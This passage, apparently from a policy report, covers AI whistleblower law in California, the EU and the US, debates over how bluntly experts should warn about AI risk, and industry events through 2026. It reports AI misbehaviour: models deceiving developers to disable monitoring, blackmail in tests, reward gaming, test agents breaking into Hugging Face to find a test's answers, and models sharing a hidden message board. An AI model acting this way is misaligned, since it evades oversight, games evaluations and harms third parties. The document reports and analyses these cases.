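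California's legislature was already considering a bill that would have turned some of these requests into law. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether their models could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm. The bill would also have protected workers, including some contractors, who told state officials that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had broken no law.

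OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would drive engineers and companies out of California and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after the legislature made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, though he called the decision tough.

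Saunders and Kokotajlo answered OpenAI in a letter, saying they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. They pointed out that Altman had often called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for and guard against these dangers.

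The signers from OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly supported a law that their employers were lobbying to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. That charge is easier to make in Anthropic's case, where employees and management largely agreed.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a company used a model in a high-risk setting. Size is an imperfect measure of danger, but that is at least as much a reason to extend a law as to reject it. His objections did not concern the bill's whistleblower protections, but the veto blocked those too.

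### The law by December 2026

Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. European law began to cover AI whistleblowers in 2026, while a US federal bill had still not received a vote.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Extends to the AI Act from August 2026 | Not yet law |
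| Who may report | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee, if the law has been broken | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Breaches of EU law | Violations of federal law; weak security; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
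| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Remedy | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Temporary court orders, compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Public statements | Not covered | Covered on conditions | Not covered |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. In the text published by FindLaw, such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act does not cover a cyberattack that a person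 directs the model to carry out, however large.

It is also unclear who may report such a danger. LawAI thinks a court could read "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents to cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The act probably leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so in January 2026 LawAI could find only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, publicly known to have trained a model large enough for the act to apply.

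The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and report to their directors every quarter. An employee may use the channel in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. LawAI warns that an employee who reports a hunch may have no claim under the act if the company finds out who she is.

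SB 53 is stronger once a dispute reaches court. According to FindLaw, an employee must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where this rule could matter. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The rule might not have helped her, because a product's danger to children may not count as a catastrophic risk. LawAI adds that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the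 employee.

SB 53 doesn't protect employees who warn the public, because its list of recipients includes neither the public nor the press. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* incorrectly describes the act as protecting them.

Of these laws, only the European Union's 2019 directive protects public statements. A worker may go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of irreversible damage. If her employer then treats her badly, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. It generally cannot sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary. LawAI notes that the directive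 also protects family members, which matters in an industry where couples often work for the same few companies.

In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the European Commission, opened an online tool through which people who work with AI developers can report anonymously and receive replies. The directive protects workers only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law, so reporting a danger is not enough in itself. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious danger may well be evidence of a breach.

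Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators sponsored the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Under the bill, an employee could complain to the Secretary of Labor, then sue in federal court, with a jury, if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive the employee's rights or require private arbitration first. The bill provides no payment to whistleblowers, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission gives some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects.

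Twenty-two advocacy groups backed the bill in 2025, but it did not reach a vote. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That month two members of the House released a draft AI law that would also have protected whistleblowers but would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the negotiations over it.

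### A lawful training run

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco keeps the computers running while models train. The company's latest model deceived its developers to disable a monitoring tool. The company reported this to the state, as SB 53 requires, and has followed its published safety plan. It now intends to train a much larger model, and no law forbids it from doing so. The engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that nobody will be able to contain the new model.

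If she tells her manager or the attorney general, SB 53 protects her only if a court decides that her job includes addressing the risk of critical incidents. She might not find out whether she is protected until after the company has dismissed her. A colleague on the safety team is in a better position, but he needs reasonable cause to believe that the model could evade control and harm more than 50 people in one incident. He would have to explain how it could do this, for example by copying itself to outside servers and shutting down hospital systems.

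Even a report that meets the standard may not change anything. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company act. The engineer would have firmer legal ground for reporting that the company had skipped a test promised in its safety plan than for reporting the danger that worries her. She could report the skipped test whatever her job, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

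The federal bill would cover the engineer regardless of her role and would let her go to Congress. She would need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". The phrase comes from the law that protects government employees, and a federal appeals court said in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, when it may occur and how serious it would be. Her case is strong on seriousness and fairly strong on likelihood, but she cannot say when the harm would come. Insiders who warn about AI often have this problem, and a company's lawyers would probably press her on it.

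That case concerned Teresa Chambers, who lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and monuments safe. She eventually won reinstatement. The AI bill borrows its standard of danger from the law that protected her, but it would not protect the engineer for speaking to a newspaper. The bill's remedies of reinstatement and double pay might repair the engineer's career, but the training run could easily be over before the Secretary of Labor made a decision.

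If she worked in the company's Paris office, she could report to the AI Office that the company had not done enough to reduce systemic risk. The company would answer that the run was lawful, but the directive protects a worker whose mistake is reasonable. The AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, so it could do more with her report than California's attorney general. She could go to a newspaper the same day if she reasonably feared irreversible damage. She could still use the AI Office's online tool if she worked in San Francisco, but European employment protections would probably not apply to her American contract.

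Her remaining option in California is to resign and speak publicly, as Leike did. OpenAI, at least, has promised not to take back vested equity from people who do this. But internal test results would still be confidential, so she would have to leave out the evidence most likely to persuade people.

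## January 2025 to June 2026: louder warnings and the charge of self-interest

Confidentiality agreements usually cover test results and plans but not opinions. An engineer who cannot reveal what a model did in testing can still tell a reporter that she thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, thought that far too few people did this. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped work on AGI, and that continuing meant more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. They said the same people asked for something milder in public.

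Leahy and Alfour argued that experts who hold back do harm even when everything they say is true. Officials judge the danger partly by how worried experts seem. Each expert who holds back makes the next one look more like a crank for speaking frankly. People who agree only in private also never gain the common knowledge they would need to act together. Leahy and Alfour told anyone who disputed this to write publicly that AGI progress should stop.

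*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* called the habit "lying for personal gain". In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour explained that he counted as a lie anything, including an omission, that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. That is much broader than the ordinary meaning. A commenter on the first piece wrote that "personal gain" was a strange description of people who want influence to prevent a catastrophe.

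Another commenter used a 2023 Senate hearing as a test case. Senator Gary Peters had asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, how great a risk AGI posed and whether it was likely to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, and listed measures such as outside audits that would help whether AGI was near or far. The commenter believed that Matheny was more worried than he let on. Outsiders cannot check that. "I don't know" is an honest answer to a question about dates, but the senator learned little from it about how frightened the experts were.

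People who knew Washington defended restraint. They argued that congressional staff have little time and judge a proposal partly by who else supports it. If an amateur warns staff about machines taking over and then asks for a licensing law, they may laugh about the meeting and dismiss the next group that proposes the same law. A commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy thought this does happen. The commenter guessed that some people in the field campaigned on AI-designed bioweapons, which they did fear, because that danger was easier to defend than the AI takeover they feared more. A contributor to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* had once complained much as Leahy and Alfour did, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

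The best reply to Leahy and Alfour came from a commenter who argued that AI researchers could be open about the chance of catastrophe without calling for a halt. Climate scientists, the commenter said, had helped their cause by saying publicly that climate change was a real risk, while pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. Some of the people accused of hiding their views did not think a halt was the right policy, so their moderate requests were sincere.

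Nate Soares of MIRI returned to the subject in June 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. They treat extinction as a shameful topic if the speaker seems ashamed to raise it, and take it more seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious and widely recognized threat. In the discussion under the post, he rejected the common argument that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. He wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is tiny, so people who say this are misdescribing the dispute. He also disliked the word "risks" from anyone who believes the world is already heading for disaster.

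A sympathetic critic agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Soares and the defenders of restraint all drew on their own conversations. None had measured how officials respond to blunt and cautious versions of the same warning, so it remains unclear which works better.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

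On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the preamble, the institute wrote that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence.

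The preamble covers only AI that outperforms everyone at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold of "most" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at science and strategy but was poor at comforting a patient might be banned under the announcement's definition but not the preamble's.

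Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates. Most of the other prominent signatories came from outside AI, including Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and counted more than 50,000 signatures within weeks. The Future of Life Institute's later totals conflict. Its petition page gives 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, while its list of open letters gives 134,015.

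Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, named Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, among the people who did not sign. Hassabis did not sign either. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in 2023, and Musk had signed the pause letter. Max Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign, because they felt an irresistible pressure to keep up with each other. Unlike the extinction sentence, this statement would have committed them to a ban on something that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard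 Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*.

Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have each said that they would slow down if they could, or that they wished for more time. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argued that they should therefore sign it. One commenter said they might hesitate because an executive who calls for a ban and keeps building looks like a hypocrite. But an executive can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and keep building until it exists, just as a business owner can support a higher tax on her industry without paying extra in the meantime. The commenter suggested making this condition explicit in the text.

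Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that a prohibition sounds appealing only until someone explains how it would work. Companies in one country could ignore another country's ban, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide, and he feared this would create a global body with almost unchecked power. He said he would have said nothing about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. He objected to the demand for safety in advance because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the call for a prohibition as a "Stop AI" letter.

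Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, noted that Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon. If Krishnan is right, a ban on superintelligence should barely affect companies for years. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can agree on a goal first and design the policy afterwards. Tegmark compared the signers to campaigners who opposed child labour before anyone had settled the legal definition of a child. Ball answered that child labour is much easier to regulate, because an inspector can at least see a child in a factory.

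Ball was right that the signers had left out the difficult part. The consensus condition is also partly circular, because some evidence about whether superintelligence is safe would come only from building it. Scientists could learn a good deal from weaker systems, much as LeCun proposed, but they would have to agree on how far those lessons apply to superintelligence. The request is still meaningful, because someone who thinks current methods might kill everyone has a reason to want them stopped even before designing the inspection system.

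In a poll the institute published alongside the petition, 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That is an overstatement, since people who did not support the status quo may have had no opinion.

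### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who had complained in 2023 that people used long-term fears to divert attention from present harm, wrote the main rival account with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, less than two weeks after Kokotajlo and his co-authors released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe present AI, predict its future and advise on how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply small effects.

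Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that forecasters often run together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people try the products, and eventually whole industries reorganize around them. Reorganizing is slow because it depends on training, law, liability and habit. For example, factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. They took about forty years to learn to rebuild the factory around a small motor at each machine. Generative AI reached many people quickly, and about 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, but most used it rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

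If the same holds for more capable AI, people will have decades to notice harm and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine power. Companies decide how much authority to hand over, and one that lets an unreliable system run something important will usually regret it before the rest of its industry follows. The two therefore recommend resilience, or preparing society to absorb many kinds of trouble, for example through better computer security and more reporting of AI failures. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies because they think this would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security.

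Narayanan and Kapoor's case is persuasive about jobs and productivity. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in autumn 2025 that the best AI agent had completed only 2.5% of the projects in a new test built from real remote work. But AI companies adopt their own tools almost at once. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, the forty years that factories took to adopt electricity offer little reassurance. The pace of customer adoption also made no difference when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was limited and that better security, which they recommend, might have prevented it.

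### Clark's creature and Sacks's reply

In a speech in Berkeley in October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, attacked the idea that AI is an ordinary tool. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, switched on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people switch on the light and find "true creatures". He complained that some people were spending enormous sums to persuade the public that the creatures were only clothes.

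As evidence, Clark cited a program that he and Amodei had trained to play a boat-racing video game and had written about in 2016, when both were at OpenAI. It had learned to drive the boat in circles, repeatedly setting it on fire, because it could keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel without finishing the race. Clark thought that training a language model to be "helpful" had the same flaw. He also cited Anthropic's latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool. He said AI companies had reached the stage of AI that improves "bits of the next AI".

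The boat is a good illustration of how a reward can go wrong, even if the system is not a creature. Clark said his fears did not depend on whether the systems were conscious, since behaviour that nobody can explain or predict is frightening either way. But he also expected an increasingly self-aware system to think eventually about how it would like to be designed, and odd behaviour in tests is weak evidence for that much larger claim. Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, observed that Clark reached no firm conclusion about how imminent the danger was.

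Clark's requests were mild. He wanted companies to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to unions, religious leaders and others. He urged the public to force companies to release data on jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health, and publish what they know about misaligned systems. He expected some kind of crisis, and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures.

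Sacks, a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Clark's remark about air cover sounds like a strategy, but an honest person who expected a crisis would also want proposals ready.

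Sacks's account fits badly with California's SB 53, the law Anthropic had just supported. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out nearly every startup. Anthropic could still have gained from the law, since the company already did much of what it requires and a mild law may make a stricter one less likely. Sacks had spent his career investing in startups, so the same argument from financial interest could be made against him.

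### Marketing, capture or belief

If warnings are marketing, companies would issue them when they have something to sell, drop them when they put customers off, and make AI look powerful even when the evidence is poor. Some evidence supports this. O'Brien reported that mathematicians had ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for claiming that ChatGPT had solved open problems, when it had found existing solutions online. Anthropic also sells to businesses partly on its reputation for caution.

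But companies with similar products have chosen opposite messages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Meta's leaders rarely discussed extreme risks, and that LeCun, then still at the company, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. If frightening people were simply good for sales, Meta and Google would have had reason to do it too. Kokotajlo remembered colleagues at OpenAI who evidently thought fear was bad for business, saying that the company needed to sell the public on AGI or people would be angry and not let OpenAI build it.

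If the capture theory is right, big companies will support rules they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot, and will oppose rules that constrain them. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year later. In the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published proposals with similar diagnoses and remedies, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark praised Hassabis's proposal and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. Rivals would behave like this whether they wanted to keep others out or had noticed the same danger, so their agreement is little help in deciding between the two explanations. The capture theory still cannot easily explain why employees backed SB 1047.

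People who sincerely believe in the danger would probably say much the same in private as in public, and some would have said it before they had anything to sell or accepted losses for it. Clark and Amodei were writing about the boat when OpenAI was a nonprofit without a commercial product. Clark also described phoning Amodei early in the morning or late at night over the years to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right." Only the two of them can confirm those calls, but others can verify that Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity. Bengio and Hinton had no frontier product to sell.

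Sincerity explains the warnings by academics and departing staff fairly well, but executives probably have other motives too. An executive can fear a technology, notice that fear brings influence, and prefer regulations that suit the company, all without lying. Yet executives who say they fear the technology keep building it, which makes their sincerity easier to doubt. They usually answer with a version of what Hinton called "the normal excuse", that if they didn't build it, someone else would.

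None of this shows whether the danger is real. Motive should affect how far people trust a claim they cannot check, such as Anthropic's own count of how much code Claude writes. But anyone can judge the argument about rewards without knowing who gains from it.

### Amodei's essay of January 2026

Amodei began *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. He thought humanity was about to face this test. He defined "powerful AI" as systems more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He thought such systems could be one or two years away, but might take much longer.

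He described five dangers. AI systems might pursue aims of their own. Individuals could use them to make biological weapons, and governments or companies could use them to seize power. Many people could lose their jobs quickly, and such rapid change might have effects nobody had foreseen. He included AI companies among those that might abuse power and admitted that this was awkward for someone in his position. He also described tests in which Anthropic's own models deceived or blackmailed people, though such results could put off business customers.

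Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic less than his fears might suggest. He wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices and test results, with stricter rules later if the evidence justified them. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Disclosure would add little to what Anthropic already published, and the chip controls would hinder foreign competitors. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because rivals would carry on.

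Amodei's timetable is hard to reconcile with his remedy. If powerful AI may be one or two years away, a government that first passes a disclosure law, then studies the results, then writes stricter rules could easily finish too late. His reason for going slowly was that badly aimed rules can waste effort and discredit later ones, but that reason is much weaker if powerful AI is two years away than if it is ten.

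### The February departures

Several people left leading AI companies within a few days in February 2026. They left for different reasons, but many news reports presented their departures as a single wave of alarm.

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, including defences against the use of AI to make biological weapons. In a resignation letter he posted on 9 February, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organization and in society. He planned to explore a degree in poetry. His letter shows that someone close to the work was deeply uneasy. But he described no incident or decision at Anthropic, which left outsiders nothing to investigate, and he did not say that AI was about to escape control.

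Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began to test advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had nothing to sell them. She feared that advertising, though not wrong in itself, would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what users had confided, as had happened at Facebook. She proposed other ways to pay for the service, along with independent oversight of how the company used the data. Her argument did not depend on AI becoming much more capable, and readers could later check her prediction against what the company did. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

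Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Musk's company xAI, also announced that week that they were leaving, which meant that half of the twelve founders had gone. Neither gave a safety reason. Ba thanked Musk and predicted, with apparent excitement, that AI would probably begin to improve itself in a loop within a year. Musk said that reorganizing the company had meant parting with some people. Unnamed former employees complained to reporters about xAI's attitude to safety, but the founders' departures are not evidence for those complaints, since engineers leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, including to start their own.

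At most one of these four departures was a warning about losing control of AI. Sharma's came closest, but AI was only one of the crises that concerned him.

### Shumer's essay

"Something Big Is Happening" reached more people than any other warning that month, drawing tens of millions of views on X. Matt Shumer, who published it on 9 February, did not work at a frontier lab but was the chief executive of a small company that makes an AI writing assistant. He wrote it for friends and relatives and compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and almost everyone else was going about their lives.

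Shumer said AI could now do the technical part of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours, and come back to find the app built and tested. He expected the same to happen in law, finance, medicine and other office work within one to five years. He told readers to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day and save some money. He also discussed the possibility that AI would escape its makers' control, but most of the essay is about jobs.

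Shumer is only marginally an insider. He builds products on other companies' models and invests in AI startups, so he sees how the models perform for customers but has no special access to unreleased ones. He wrote that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies were shaping the future and that he was not one of them. He stood to gain commercially if people used more AI, although his essay was hardly an advertisement for his own product.

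Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the essay "weaponized hype". Shumer had given no data to show that the models could build complicated apps reliably. He had cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which had reported that models could complete tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours. Marcus pointed out that this figure is for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a job consists of three such tasks in a row and the model cannot recover from a failure, it will finish the job about one time in eight. Critics also recalled that in 2024 Shumer had announced a model with remarkable test scores, and that he later apologized after others could not reproduce them.

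Shumer's record is a reason to want independent evidence, and there was some. Other programmers were reporting the same change in their work, and METR's measurements were rising quickly whichever success rate one chose. His argument was weaker when he extended it to law and medicine. An AI program can test its code by running it, while a lawyer may wait years to learn that a contract was badly drafted.

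### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, tied safety measures to its models' abilities. The company promised to pause if a model became dangerous in some specified way before adequate protections were in place. People who favoured moderate requests often pointed to such policies as the practical alternative to a general halt.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise. It would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it would publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that stopping training while competitors rushed ahead would not help anyone.

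Kaplan's reasoning is coherent, but it applied equally in 2023. A promise to pause matters mainly when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one when that time seemed to be approaching. The change supports Leahy and Alfour's old suspicion that moderate commitments mostly made the race look respectable, as well as the long-standing argument that only governments could enforce such promises.

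Just over three months later, on 4 June, Anthropic published "When AI builds itself" and became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The paper warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not say it was time to do so.

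The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic most wants everyone to be able to stop together and least wants to stop alone. Amodei had still called substantial slowing untenable in January, so the company's view of what was possible had changed a lot in a few months, perhaps because Claude was doing so much more of its work. The June paper also required very little of Anthropic. It asked for a restraint that depended on governments and every major competitor, after the company had given up one in February that it could have applied alone. A promise to stop whenever named rivals also stopped, under inspection, would have been better evidence of its intentions.

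## July 2026: more than 1,100 lab employees ask for a way to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, identified the two models involved as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement several days before OpenAI realized that its own test was the source.

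The damage was limited, but OpenAI had failed to notice what its most capable systems were doing. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that some of its models had also shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that the company found out only after the break-in. Axios reported that Altman told an interviewer the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Mo Bavarian, who had spent years at OpenAI making models more capable, wrote that he used to think alignment work was premature because much of it would probably prove useless, which was roughly Ng's view in 2015. He now thought alignment was the most critical problem people faced.

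More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after the disclosure of the attack. The letter does not mention the attack, though the timing suggests that the attack prompted it. Of the 70 people who had added public comments by that evening, only Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the attack, calling it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". Most of the others wrote about where AI research was heading. Anthropic had already asked in June for a coordinated way to pause, so the attack's effect was probably to bring the letter more attention and signatures. Amodei relied on the attack more heavily when he called for slower progress in September.

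### What the signers asked for

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is about 150 words long.

The signers begin by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this "is not guaranteed". They then say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The companies' own chief scientists are well placed to say what the companies believe. The signers admit that nobody can easily predict how much automation would speed up progress, but they see a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

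The employees write that companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" so that they can deal with emerging risks, improve security and oversee AI more closely. They appeal to a government rather than their own managers because, they write, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

Before making their request, the employees refer to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing new models, with few published rules. Nolan notes that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Mowshowitz reads the quoted phrase as a pitch to the White House, because it presents the request as an extension of existing policy.

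The letter's signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The request would not require anyone to use the tools, which many people missed. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC11, reported in its opening that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down. In August Senator Sanders cited the letter when he told Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to pause at once. He also quoted their companies' past promises to pause, including one from 2023 that Anthropic had already withdrawn.

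The signers do not define "pace". Dean Ball had attacked the 2025 petition against superintelligence, but he later joined OpenAI and signed this letter. He said that he and most signers he knew meant temporarily slowing AI progress to a rate still much faster than today's. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car. He wrote that pacing means not bolting on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. If AI never speeds up its own development much, such a limit would never take effect.

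They do not describe the tools either. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wanted much more clarity about what the ability to pace would mean. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published several options, such as requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety, or to make a reasoned case that a system is safe before they go ahead. Checking compliance is harder. Mowshowitz points to research from MIRI showing that repeating a model's internal calculations gives exactly the same results if enough details were recorded. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work and compare the results. This would catch false declarations but would not find undeclared data centres.

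### Who signed

akrolsmir copied the public list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, of which 867 were named and 267 anonymous. The total had reached 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 on 2 August. Anthropic employees made up almost half of the first list. Mowshowitz found nobody from Musk's company xAI among the prominent names.

The table compares the first list with estimates that Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made that evening from slightly higher totals.

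| Company | Signers on the first list | Signers in Trask's count | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
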